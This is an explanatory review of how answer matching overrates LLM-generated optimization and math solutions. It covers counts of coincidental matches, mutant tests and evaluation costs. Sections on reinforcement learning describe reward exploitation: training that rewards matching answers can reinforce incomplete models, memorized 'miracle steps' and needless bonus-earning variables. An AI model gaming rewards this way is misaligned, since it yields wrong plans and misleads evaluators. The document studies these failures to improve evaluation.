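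Despite this objection, a judge can find errors that solver-based tests miss. After Li and Hai set aside the doubled objectives and redundant constraints, 108 mutants remained. The vote of five caught 43 of these that the battery missed, while the battery caught only one that the vote missed. A judge can notice, for example, that a sentence about paint has no counterpart in the model, even without a separate statement of the problem.

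The reply is stronger when the judge reports an error than when it approves a model. If the judge quotes the sentence about paint and says no constraint matches it, a person can check this quickly. But if the judge misreads the sentence and approves the model, the person has no particular line to check and would have to repeat the whole review to find the error.

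## How often a matching answer hides a wrong model

Researchers in four studies counted how many outputs with answers matching the reference had something wrong with them. The overall figures range from 1.1% to 12.1%, with one generator at 31.1%, but the researchers didn't all count the same thing.

| Study | Outputs with matching answers | What the count covers | Result | Bearing on the true share of wrong models |
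|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4,788, from 13 generators | Outputs in which experts found a fault | 580 (12.1%) | An estimate, not a bound |
| Wu and colleagues | 359, from DeepSeek V4 Flash | Outputs in which reviewers found a fault | 4 (1.1%) | An estimate, probably low |
| Li and Hai | 562, from Qwen2.5-7B | Faulty models among the 155 that their tests flagged | About 36 (6.4%) | A lower bound |
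| Zhang and colleagues | 4,931, from six sizes of Qwen2.5 | Outputs without a proof that the mathematics and code agree | 343 (7.0%) | An upper bound on disagreement only |

### Reading every matching output

The largest count comes from the expert labels for OptArgus. Li and colleagues gave 484 problems to each of 13 generators, and the experts read every output, whether or not its answer matched.

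| Generator | Matching answers | Faulty among them | Share faulty | Matching and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 388 | 4 | 1.0% | 384 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 429 | 17 | 4.0% | 412 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 414 | 21 | 5.1% | 393 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 398 | 21 | 5.3% | 377 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 409 | 23 | 5.6% | 386 |
| Qwen3-8B | 375 | 26 | 6.9% | 349 |
| LLMOPT, 14B | 369 | 50 | 13.6% | 319 |
| OptMATH, 7B | 402 | 58 | 14.4% | 344 |
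| Qwen3-4B | 76 | 11 | 14.5% | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 394 | 66 | 16.8% | 328 |
| Solver-Informed RL, 7B | 437 | 89 | 20.4% | 348 |
| Qwen3-32B | 343 | 84 | 24.5% | 259 |
| ORLM, 8B | 354 | 110 | 31.1% | 244 |

LLMOPT, OptMATH, Solver-Informed RL and ORLM are small language models fine-tuned for optimization modelling. Across the four, 19.7% of matching answers came from faulty outputs, compared with 8.5% for the nine general-purpose generators.

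Errors in the answer key should have little effect on these figures. Six experts checked the problems, reference models and answers beforehand and kept only problems with a clear meaning. Every output that the experts judged fully correct also had a matching answer.

But most of the problems were easy. Almost half came from MAMO's easy set, and only 46 came from its complex set or IndustryOR. Li and colleagues also left out stronger generators, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they would have made too few errors on these problems to study. The 12.1% therefore describes this group of generators and shouldn't be read as a typical rate.

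The count also depends on what the experts regarded as a fault. The most common fault was an error in the variables, such as allowing fractions where only whole units make sense. It appeared in 1,126 of the 2,084 faulty outputs, a total that includes outputs with wrong answers. Of Qwen3-32B's 225 faulty outputs, only 35 had no variable error, so at least 49 of its 84 coincidental matches had one. A reviewer less strict about fractions might have accepted some of these.

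Wu and colleagues found far fewer coincidental matches when they read all 359 matching outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash. With so few cases, chance alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.8%. Their published accuracies show how the matches divide between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Matching answers | Wrong models among them |
|---|---|---|
| NLP4LP | 178 | 1 |
| MAMO, complex | 53 | 0 |
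| BWOR | 45 | 1 |
| IndustryOR | 42 | 2 |
| OptMATH-Bench | 39 | 0 |
| ComplexOR | 2 | 0 |

The generator matched the reference on only 44.8% of the problems in these benchmarks, which are harder than the ones Li and colleagues used. Even so, its share of coincidental matches was well below the 5.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier generator from the same company.

The newer generator may be better, but the reviewers' standards probably explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues looked for "substantive inconsistencies", and none of their four cases involved whole numbers, while 69 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 91 faulty outputs had a variable error. The reviewers of the 359 outputs presumably also knew that the answers were right, which could have made them less suspicious. Both points suggest that 1.1% is more likely too low than too high.

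### Reviewing only the flagged models

Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to eight models for each NL4OPT problem, and 562 of them had matching answers. Li and Hai's battery of tests flagged 155 of these. On review, five of the flagged models had a real violation of the kind the tests look for, such as a capacity limit written as "at least". About 31 others had a different fault, such as an invented constraint.

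The remaining 119 flags were false alarms, which arose because a language model had mislabelled the numbers in the text.

At least 36 of the 562 models (6.4%) were faulty. The true share could be much higher, because nobody reviewed the 407 models that passed. In this setting the tests also can't detect a missing constraint, which is one of the errors most likely to leave the answer unchanged.

Even the lower bound is somewhat uncertain. Some of the 31 models had "vacuous" constraints, which rule out nothing and so may do no harm. People rechecked only part of a language model's first review, so some labels may come from the language model alone. The 562 models can include several for the same problem, so a mistake that Qwen repeated in all eight attempts would count eight times.

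A count of flags can't replace a review because many flags are false alarms. In the study by Wu and colleagues, OPT-Kraken flagged 14.8% of the 359 matching outputs for further checks or repair, but people found only 1.1% to be wrong.

### Agreement between mathematics and code

Zhang and colleagues checked something narrower, whether each output's mathematics agreed with its code. Their logic solver proved agreement in 4,588 of the 4,931 outputs with matching answers. The other 343 include proven differences, but also outputs where the mathematics was missing or unreadable, or where the solver was inconclusive.

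Most of the 343 came from the smallest generators:

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Matching answers | Agreement not proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 213 | 136 | 64% |
| 3B | 278 | 97 | 35% |
| 7B | 801 | 57 | 7.1% |
| 14B | 860 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 32B | 1,326 | 27 | 2.0% |
| 72B | 1,453 | 16 | 1.1% |

The 7.0% is an upper bound on how often the mathematics and code differed. The share of wrong models could be lower, since undecided pairs may be correct, or higher, since the mathematics and code may agree but both omit the same requirement.

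Zhang and colleagues also checked two existing modelling systems. They couldn't show agreement for 17 of 647 matching answers (2.6%) from OptiMUS-0.3, which builds a formulation in separate stages, or for 207 of 1,885 (11.0%) from OptiMind. The two rates aren't directly comparable because language models had to judge most of OptiMind's pairs.

### Which errors leave the value unchanged

Mutants show more clearly how the type of error matters, because the researchers know exactly what they changed. Li and Hai made 5,545 mutants with eight types of error that can affect the best plan, and 1,321 of them (23.8%) still had the correct optimal value. Zhang and colleagues edited reference models in five ways and used their logic solver to confirm that 10,781 of the edits changed the problem. Comparing optimal values missed 4,721 of these edits (43.8%).

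| Error | Value unchanged, Li and Hai | Value unchanged, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize and minimize switched | 1% | Not tested |
| Constraint reversed | 5% | 13.2% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 12% | Not tested |
| Objective term left out | 15% | Not tested |
| Two products' numbers swapped in one constraint | 33% | Not tested |
| Limit replaced by a fixed number | 34% | Not tested |
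| Coefficient replaced by a fixed number | 36% | Not tested |
| Limit tightened | Not tested | 36.5% |
| Constraint left out | 42% | 53.5% |
| Coefficient changed | Not tested | 62.7% |
| Whole-number requirement dropped | Not tested | 63.6% |

The order is what the mechanics would lead one to expect, with missing constraints far harder to notice than reversed ones.

Some edits do not make the model wrong. Zhang and colleagues made 12,831 edits and found that 1,948 left an equivalent model, including 298 of the 2,926 deleted constraints. They excluded these from the rates in the table. Li and Hai's rates may include such edits, so a few of their unchanged values could come from models that were still correct.

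#### Why mutants don't show how often this happens

The overall figures of 23.8% and 43.8% depend on the mix of errors, which the researchers chose. Li and Hai created up to three mutants of each type from each correct model. If half the mutants had a missing constraint and half had a reversed one, the rates for those two types would give an overall figure of 23.5%. With nine missing-constraint mutants for every reversed-constraint mutant, the figure would be 38.3%.

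Real outputs contain a different mix of errors from Li and Hai's mutants. Variable errors were the most common kind in the outputs that experts labelled for OptArgus, but none of the mutants drops a whole-number requirement. Each mutant also has only one error, whereas a real output may have several, and answer matching will usually catch the model if even one of them changes the value.

Mutants also leave out the correct models. To get from the share of errors that stay hidden to the share of matching answers that are wrong, we need to know how often the generator makes errors in the first place. Let w be the share of all outputs that are wrong, and k the share of wrong outputs that still return the right value. If every correct model matches, then

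share of matching answers that are wrong = wk / (wk + 1 − w).

Suppose k, the share of wrong models that still give a matching answer, is 23.8%, as it was for Li and Hai's mutants. Then 19% of a generator's matching answers come from wrong models if half of its models are wrong, and 2.6% do if a tenth are wrong.

The labels for OptArgus give both numbers for real generators:

| Generator | Outputs that are wrong (w) | Wrong outputs that match (k) | Matching answers that are wrong |
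|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.5% | 37.3% | 24.5% |
| Solver-Informed RL, 7B | 28.1% | 65.4% | 20.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 14.9% | 23.6% | 4.0% |

Faults appeared in the code of 82% of Qwen3-4B's outputs, but few of those outputs returned the right value, so its errors were rarely hidden. However, it got so few problems right that a handful of coincidental matches makes up a large share of its score. The generator from *Solver-Informed RL* made far fewer errors, but nearly two thirds of them left the answer unchanged.

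Over all 13 generators, k was 27.8%, so answer matching missed 580 of the 2,084 faulty outputs. It raised no false alarms on these carefully checked problems, which gives it an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.617 for OptArgus. Matching against a reliable reference value therefore detects wrong models better than OptArgus does, though OptArgus does not need a reference value.

In the study by Wu and colleagues, k was much lower. Reviewers confirmed that 321 of the outputs with wrong answers had unfaithful models, and found only four wrong models among the outputs with matching answers. So at most about 1.2% of the known wrong models gave matching answers, unless the reviewers missed many others that did.

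### When rankings change

If coincidental matches inflated every generator's score by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. The expert labels show that they don't.

The generator from *Solver-Informed RL* had the most matching answers, 437 of 484, followed by Kimi-K2.5 with 429. Answer matching therefore puts Solver-Informed RL first, by 1.7 percentage points. But 89 of its matching outputs were faulty, compared with 17 of Kimi's:

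- Solver-Informed RL: 437 − 89 = 348 correct models, or 71.9%
- Kimi-K2.5: 429 − 17 = 412 correct models, or 85.1%

Kimi is now ahead by 13.2 points, and Solver-Informed RL drops to seventh. Given Kimi's results, Solver-Informed RL would have lost first place if more than 5.7% of its matches were faulty, and 20.4% were.

MiniMax-M2.5 also rises from eighth to fourth, and OptMATH falls from fifth to eighth. ORLM had 11 more matching answers than Qwen3-32B but 15 fewer correct models. Some differences are too small to mean much, such as Qwen3-8B's lead of one correct model over Solver-Informed RL.

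Answer matching is more reliable for ranking the strongest general-purpose generators. Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus keep the same order under both measures. The six Qwen2.5 generators also keep their order if the count includes only matching answers whose mathematics and code are proven to agree. The risk of a misleading ranking is greatest when comparing different kinds of generator, such as a small fine-tuned one and a large general-purpose one. A gap of a point or two between them, like those that *Solver-Informed RL* reports on NL4OPT, is weak evidence of which one writes correct models more often.

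Repair systems can change places as well. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Opt-Verifier produced more right answers than ReLoop, but fewer with mathematics and code that provably agreed:

| Outputs | Right answers | Right answers with proven agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 4,931 | 4,588 |
| After ReLoop | 5,760 | 4,744 |
| After Opt-Verifier | 7,070 | 3,807 |

Opt-Verifier made the outputs worse by the stricter measure. Its additional right answers may still have come from correct programs, because a revised program can be correct while the written mathematics still contains the original mistake. Someone who wants only the program may care more about the higher number of right answers.

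### Do stronger generators have fewer coincidental matches?

Stronger generators probably have fewer faulty matches, but size alone is a poor guide. Qwen3-32B's share of faulty matches was more than three times that of Qwen3-8B. A high score doesn't guarantee a low share either, since the generator with the most matching answers had one of the highest shares.

In the OptArgus study, wrong models produced less than 6% of the matching answers from each of the five generators with the most correct models. This is partly circular, because every coincidental match is a wrong model and so leaves the generator with one fewer correct model. But the share must also eventually fall as the number of errors falls, however well the remaining errors are hidden. If 98 of a generator's 100 models are correct and give matching answers, at most two matches can be coincidental.

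The other studies are consistent with this. Among matching answers, the share whose mathematics and code were not proven to agree fell from 64% for the smallest Qwen2.5 generator to between 1% and 2% for the three largest. When Li and Hai replaced Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-V4-flash, the version of their tests that skips conflicting number labels flagged only one NL4OPT model, whereas with Qwen it had flagged 13 among the matching answers alone. But these tests can't detect missing constraints, so they are weak evidence about the total number of wrong models.

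If 1% to 6% of a generator's matching answers come from wrong models, errors in the answer key may distort its score more than these coincidental matches do, since Li and Hai found conflicts in 8.7% of the NL4OPT problems they compared.

None of the four studies examined matching answers from the strongest commercial generators. Wu and colleagues tested repairs on output from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the matching outputs they read were all from DeepSeek. Li and colleagues expect that stronger generators will still make structural errors on harder problems, such as those in OptMATH-Bench. More errors could produce more coincidental matches, but experts would also need much longer to check each mathematical model.

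## What happens when matching answers are rewarded in training

A coincidental match inflates a generator's score when researchers use answer matching for grading, and when they use it for training, the match also changes what the generator writes in future. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several responses to each problem, a program gives each response a reward, and an update makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends on the final answer, the update reinforces whatever led to a matching answer, including any mistakes.

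A common method, which *Beyond Verified Answers* uses, compares the responses to the same problem. A response with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward for that problem and σ is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every word of the response more likely, and a negative one makes every word less likely. The update therefore can't separate the good steps in a response from the bad ones.

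Suppose a generator writes eight models for the workshop. Three are right, two leave out the paint constraint and three leave out the desk limit. If the reward is 1 for an answer of 11 and 0 for any other answer, the three models without the desk limit get an advantage of −1.29. The other five get +0.77, including the two that leave out the paint constraint. If instead only one of the eight models answers 11, and it leaves out the paint constraint, its advantage is +2.65. Matching answers have the largest effect when they are rare, as they are on hard problems.

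Over many problems, though, a generator that regularly left out constraints would often lose the reward, since Li and Hai found that the optimal value stayed the same in 42% of such omissions. Training on varied problems should still favour complete models if the generator can write them. Training is more likely to reinforce wrong models when their errors rarely change the value, or when the generator never writes a correct model for a problem.

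### Rewards from a solver

*Solver-Informed RL* adds up several rewards for each response:

| Part | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 | The analysis, model and code are all present and in order |
| Execution | 1 | The code runs |
| Answer | 2 | The value is within 0.01 of the label |
| Bonus, in the second stage of training only | 1 | The answer is right and the LP file shows an advanced technique, such as yes-or-no variables |

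In the first stage, the workshop's model earns 3.5 points with or without the paint constraint. A model without the desk limit earns 1.5.

The training set had 10,000 problems, drawn from about 70,000 that remained after the team removed those that a larger language model usually solved. The generator started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and saw no worked examples. The scores rose on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-V3 |
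|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 65.7% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| MAMO, easy | 81.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| MAMO, complex | 17.1% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| IndustryOR | 19.0% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| OptMATH-Bench | 4.1% | 29.0% | 32.6% |

The scores before training come from a separate experiment, so corrections to the answer keys may explain part of the gain, especially on NL4OPT. Still, after training, a generator with 7 billion parameters scored as well as one with 671 billion.

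The expert labels for OptArgus are evidence that some of this progress is real. Of the four small generators fine-tuned for optimization, the one from *Solver-Informed RL* wrote the largest number of correct models, slightly more than OptMATH's generator, which learned from worked examples.

But nearly two thirds of the faulty outputs from *Solver-Informed RL*'s generator had matching answers, the highest share among the 13 generators. The next highest was 46%. Training on answers would produce this pattern if it removed the errors that change the answer and left the rest. The labels don't prove that it did, because the experts didn't read any output that the generator produced before this training.

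The bonus may have its own side effect, because a generator can earn it by adding yes-or-no variables that the problem doesn't need, as long as the answer still matches. When the team applied the bonus from the start of training, accuracy rose to 31.1% on OptMATH-Bench but fell to 92.2% on NL4OPT, which has simpler problems.

Along with the reward, training uses a penalty that discourages the generator from moving too far from its earlier way of writing models and code. Without this penalty, the share of OptMATH-Bench programs that ran fell from 88.1% to 72.5%, and the paper reports that the generator tended to add irrelevant constraints based on a problem's background story.

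### Rewards for agreement

*Beyond Verified Answers* uses no labels. Its method runs all the responses to a problem, groups those with the same optimal value, and rewards the largest group. It then uses the LP file of one response in that group in place of a reference model. If a response outside the group differs from this file in its variables, objective, constraints or code, a further update corrects the parts that differ.

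Five of the eight workshop models return 11, making them the largest group. Two of those five lack the paint constraint, and either could supply the stand-in. The responses without the desk limit do include the paint constraint, so the correction could teach the generator to add the desk limit and drop the paint constraint.

Comparing the LP files within the winning group would reveal that they differ, but the method compares structure only for responses outside the group. The paper reports higher accuracy than training on agreement alone, but it measures accuracy by matching answers, which would miss this kind of damage.

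### Flawed solutions in written mathematics

Written mathematics gives more direct evidence because people can read a solution line by line. A flawed derivation that ends in the right answer corresponds to a wrong model that produces a matching value.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built ORGEval, studied six open language models in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. Three were general-purpose Llama models and three were Qwen models specialized in mathematics. The problems came from school competitions and olympiads. Human annotators read solutions with matching answers and looked for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They could ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer.

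One problem defines 4$ as a tower of twenty-four 24s, each the exponent of the one below, and asks for its last digit. A Qwen model used a tower of only a few 24s and still got the correct answer, 6. The shorter tower has the same last digit because 24 raised to any positive even power ends in 6. In another case, a Llama model listed seven steps that would solve the problem, carried out none of them, and gave the right answer.

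Flawed solutions made up a larger share of matching answers on harder problems. On AIME, a difficult American competition, the share was also larger for general-purpose models than for mathematical ones. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a smaller share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

#### Sampling more answers

Wang and colleagues had a language model attempt each problem up to 256 times, using a separate model to score complete solutions and pick the best, or to guide the search one step at a time. Accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts, whether they checked only the answer or the whole solution. But a gap between the two measures remained throughout, so more sampling didn't get rid of the flawed solutions.

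The problem was worse for pass@N, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts has the right answer. Suppose a language model can't solve a problem but reaches the right answer by a flawed method 1% of the time. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer, even though none of its solutions will be sound.

Many training methods sample a large number of solutions, keep those with matching answers, and train on them. Wang and colleagues argue that a language model trained this way may learn mainly the answers and not how to reach them, but they didn't run a training experiment to test this.

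### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, did run one. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Annotators then sorted the flaws in its matching solutions into six types. Most have a counterpart in optimization:

| Type of flaw | Cases | Example | Counterpart in an optimization model |
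|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Dividing by x without ruling out zero, when x turns out to be 2 | A missing constraint that the best plan obeys |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | Errors that cancel |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | A model that is right only for the data given |
| Miracle step | 21 | Confused algebra, followed suddenly by the correct x = 1003 | A program that prints a remembered number |
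| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one is | An extra constraint that the best plan obeys |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | A wrong number that the best plan doesn't use |

A miracle step is a jump to a correct result that doesn't follow from the work before it. To find the source of these results, Mang and colleagues made the language model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 likeliest answers. These included the right answer for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws. A likely explanation is that the model memorized the answers in earlier training, though the team says the evidence is only a correlation.

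Miracle steps are probably less of a danger in optimization because the solver computes the number from the model. A remembered answer helps only if the program prints it without solving anything. The neglected precondition, the most common flaw in the table, applies to optimization much more readily.

Mang and colleagues also tested leading systems of the time on 32 questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 matching answers (13.8%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). The team chose questions that its small language model had answered correctly only by flawed routes, so these rates don't apply to questions in general. The annotators found o4-mini's solutions hard to judge because they were so brief, which may have raised its figure.

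### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues then trained a second copy of the same small language model, replacing the answer-only reward with one based on rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, which accepts any valid method but requires the solution to check the method's conditions and justify each step. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and another small language model learned to predict the scores. Its predictions served as the new reward.

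| | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with at least one matching answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Matching answers that people checked, from all four test sets | 403 | 457 |
| Flawed solutions among those | 152 (37.7%) | 153 (33.5%) |

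The first three rows suggest a large improvement. The 71% drop in miracle steps probably overstates it, because the count leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks. A language model trained on rubric scores may well produce more of these solutions.

The human labels show a smaller change. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but the number of flawed ones stayed almost the same. The more likely explanation for the difference is that the rubric reward helps most on hard problems with many attempts, not that the automatic judge was biased. Gemini graded the AIME solutions, and when the team compared its verdicts with the human labels, it had wrongly rejected similar shares of the sound solutions from the two language models, 16% for the first and 17% for the second.

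The experiment shows that the rubric reward worked better than the answer-only reward. It doesn't show that answer-only training made the reasoning worse than before, because it compares two trained versions.

The rubric reward doesn't reliably detect flaws either. Of the solutions that the small scoring model gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed. Its F1 score for finding flaws was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small language model that checked for the six types of flaw without a rubric and 0.38 for an existing model that scores individual steps.

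### Grading each step of an optimization model

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *StepORLM*, start from the same concern, that a correct answer can reinforce flawed reasoning. They train a generator together with a critic, a language model that reads a complete response and marks each step right or wrong. For each problem, the generator writes four responses. A program forms pairs and trains the generator to prefer one response in each pair:

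1. If only one response has the right answer, it wins, and the pair gets the full weight of 1.
2. Otherwise, the response with the larger share of correct steps wins, and the weight is the difference between the two shares.

The critic therefore affects the result only when both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose one response models the workshop correctly but gives profits in cents, and another leaves out the paint constraint. The faulty model returns the correct answer, 11, so its response wins with full weight regardless of the critic's output.

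If both responses return 11, the critic can favour the one that includes the paint constraint. But if omitting the constraint makes only one step in ten wrong, the pair has a weight of 0.1, so the training signal against a coincidental match is a tenth as strong as the signal in favour of a matching answer.

The critic's training adds to the problem because Zhou and colleagues retrain it only on those of its own critiques whose verdict agrees with the solver's. The program discards a critique that rejects a matching model for omitting the paint constraint, but keeps one that overlooks the omission and approves the model. The critic therefore learns least from wrong models with matching answers, where a second opinion would be most useful.

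A rule for preparing the first training examples carries a similar risk. When several solutions to a question pass validation, the program keeps the one with the best objective value. Leaving out a constraint can never make the best value worse, so this rule can favour incomplete models.

*StepORLM* reports the best results on six benchmarks, which researchers normally score by the final answer. Given how the training works, those gains are good evidence that the model's answers match more often, but weak evidence that a smaller share of the matches is coincidental.

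Training on worked examples isn't a safe alternative by itself. *OR-PRM*, which trains a model to grade solution steps, found severe flaws in over 30% of the annotations in existing training sets.

### Testing the constraints directly

A reward can instead test which plans the generated model allows. In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) do this for vehicle routing, where the task is to plan the cheapest delivery routes from a depot. A routing model needs a rule against loops that never visit the depot. A model without the rule still returns the right value if such loops wouldn't lower the cost with the given data.

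Their method, constraint injection, works as follows:

1. A program builds one feasible plan, then alters it to make several plans that each break one kind of constraint.
2. It replaces the generated model's objective with a constant and forces the model to use one of these plans.
3. The solver reports whether the plan is feasible. The model must accept the feasible plan and reject all the others.
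4. The original model's optimal value must also match the reference.

Some constraints have too much slack for a small alteration to break them, so the program changes the data as well. In one example, two vehicles carry loads of 14.5 and 16.1. Moving a customer from one route to the other changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6. The program then sets the vehicle capacity to 17.48, which allows the original plan but not the altered one.

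For the workshop, the counterexamples from the ORSMT comparison could serve as test plans. A model without the paint constraint would wrongly accept the plan of 4 shelves and no desks, and the "exactly 4" model would wrongly reject the plan of 1 desk and no shelves.

The result depends on which plans are checked. If the feasible plan were 3 desks and 1 shelf, the "exactly 4" model would pass, because that plan has exactly 4 items. Luo and colleagues use only one feasible plan for each problem, so their check misses any false constraint that the plan happens to satisfy.

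VRPCoder's training uses the tests twice, to filter the worked examples for the first stage and as a reward in the second. The generator has 8 billion parameters and solved 93% of the problems in the paper's routing benchmark, 28 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78 points more than the best earlier generator built for optimization.

Those gaps don't isolate the effect of the reward, because VRPCoder trained on 18 of the benchmark's 21 kinds of routing problem and the other generators weren't specialized for routing. Still, there is better reason to expect faithful models from VRPCoder than from *StepORLM*, because VRPCoder's training doesn't reward omitting a tested constraint. A model that does so fails the injection test even when its cost is right. This protection covers only the kinds of constraint that the tests break. Experts also had to write a correct model for each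 kind of routing problem before the program could build the tests.

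## What the checks cost and how to combine them

Like constraint injection, most checks need something that a person has to prepare, and the preparation often costs more than running the check.

| Check | What it needs | Cost per model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A reference value | One solve | Errors that leave the value unchanged |
| Checking the returned plan | A script of the problem's limits | Almost nothing after the solve | Errors that this plan doesn't reveal |
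| Re-solving with new data | A reference model and new data | Two solves per data set | Errors that don't change the value on those data |
| Graph comparison | A reference model | 0.2 to 32 seconds on large instances | Wrong constants in the objective (it also rejects correct models written differently) |
| Logic solver, mathematics against code | Both versions in readable form | 0.65 seconds (median) | Errors that the mathematics and the code share |
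| Lean proof | A reference model and a rule for converting the data | About 7 minutes and $1.18 | Errors that the reference shares |
| Li and Hai's battery | Numbers labelled with their roles | 25 solves, 0.014 seconds | Missing constraints, unless it also has a separate statement of the problem |
| Language-model judge | The problem text | One to five calls | Misreadings it shares with the generator (it also raises many false alarms) |
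| Expert review | The problem text and an expert | Skilled working time | Oversights, and ambiguities that only the client can settle |

### Computing, language models and people

For small models, computing time hardly matters. Li and Hai estimate that their battery of checks takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to generate the mathematical model with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The number of solves grows with the size of the problem, and the bakery example, which has 22 numbers, took 102 solves. Zhang and colleagues ran their logic solver on 3,034 problems under two settings in about nine minutes, working on eight problems at a time.

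Checking large models can take much longer. For one with 372,000 constraints, the logic solver needed 283 seconds to translate the model and another 108 seconds to establish that a feasible plan existed. One query took 5,656 seconds when the solver used every constraint, but 2.6 seconds when it used only the nearby ones.

Language-model calls add up faster, especially when a system repairs models as well as judging them. Zhang and colleagues recorded the work that three systems did on the same 18,204 outputs:

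| System | Calls | Tokens, estimated | Net gain in right answers | Tokens per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLoop | 5,653 | 16.0 million | 829 | 19,300 |
| ORSMT | 15,249 | 46.1 million | 2,378 | 19,400 |
| Opt-Verifier | 81,458 | 120.7 million | 2,139 | 56,400 |

A system can make fewer calls by choosing which specialist reviewers to use. Li and colleagues found that OptArgus, which does this, made 53.6% fewer specialist calls and used 33.7% fewer tokens than a version that always called all four specialists, though calling all four improved some scores slightly. The full run over 6,292 outputs took about 8 hours, with many audits running in parallel.

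Expert time is usually the largest cost. At ten minutes each, an expert would need more than 1,000 hours to read those 6,292 outputs. Li and colleagues had experts label only the four broad families of error, because they judged that choosing among all 83 types would be slower, more expensive and less reliable.

Labelling the numbers with their roles has a drawback too, even when a language model does it. Qwen2.5-7B failed to produce a readable list for many of the harder problems, so Li and Hai could evaluate only 128 of MAMO's 211 complex problems with it.

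### Why most of a judge's flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 generated models have matching answers, and 70 of them are wrong. That is 7%, between the 1.1% and 12.1% that experts found in two studies. A single answer from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 91.7% of the wrong models in Li and Hai's test and flagged 20% of the correct ones. At those rates, the judge would sort the 1,000 models as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
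|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong models | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Correct models | 186 | 744 | 930 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flags are right, because correct models far outnumber wrong ones. The judge is still useful, because only 0.8% of the 750 models it doesn't flag are wrong, compared with 7% of all the models.

If only 10 of the 1,000 models were wrong, fewer than one flag in twenty would be right.

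A majority vote of five answers does better than a single answer. It flags 65 wrong models and 109 correct ones. It takes 4,000 more calls but saves about 76 reviews, so it is worth using if a review costs more than about 50 calls.

Recall on coincidental matches may be lower than these figures assume, because the test included errors that change the optimal value, and answer matching would already have removed most of those. In Li and Hai's results, the battery caught about half of all the mutants with errors that can affect the best plan, but 40.4% of those whose value still matched. The paper gives no such breakdown for the judge. If the judge's recall on coincidental matches were 60%, it would catch 42 of the 70 wrong models and miss 28, and fewer than a fifth of its flags would be right.

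The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the test had only 60 correct models. The judge wrongly flagged 12 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. On real output from Qwen2.5-7B, the judge flagged 35.6% of the models with matching answers. At that rate it would flag 356 of the 1,000, and even if it caught all 70 wrong models, at least four in five flags would be false.

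### When reviewing the flags is worth the cost

Li and Hai give a simple rule for deciding whether to act on a check's flags. Let a review cost 1 unit and let shipping a wrong model cost ρ units. If the check raises F flags and T of them fall on wrong models, reviewing the flags costs F and avoids losses of ρT. Screening therefore pays when

ρ > F / T.

One battery of checks flagged 1,094 of 5,769 models that Qwen2.5-7B had written for four benchmarks, and 778 of the flagged models had wrong answers. That is about 1.41 reviews for each wrong answer caught, so screening is worthwhile if shipping a wrong model costs more than 1.41 times as much as a review. This assumes that the reviewer always recognizes a wrong model and that fixing it costs nothing extra.

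The threshold is this low mainly because the generator was weak. About two thirds of the 5,769 models had wrong answers, so an expert who reviewed every model would break even at a ratio of 1.52. The battery's flags were only slightly better than choosing models at random. ReLoop's 5% rule did worse than random choice, since fewer than 64% of its 3,508 flags fell on models with wrong answers, while 66% of all the models had wrong answers.

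The battery's flags are much more accurate when it skips tests that depend on a doubtful label, but it also catches fewer wrong models. On NL4OPT, skipping these tests raised the share of flags that fell on wrong answers from 62.7% to 92.0%, which lowers the break-even ratio from 1.59 to 1.09.

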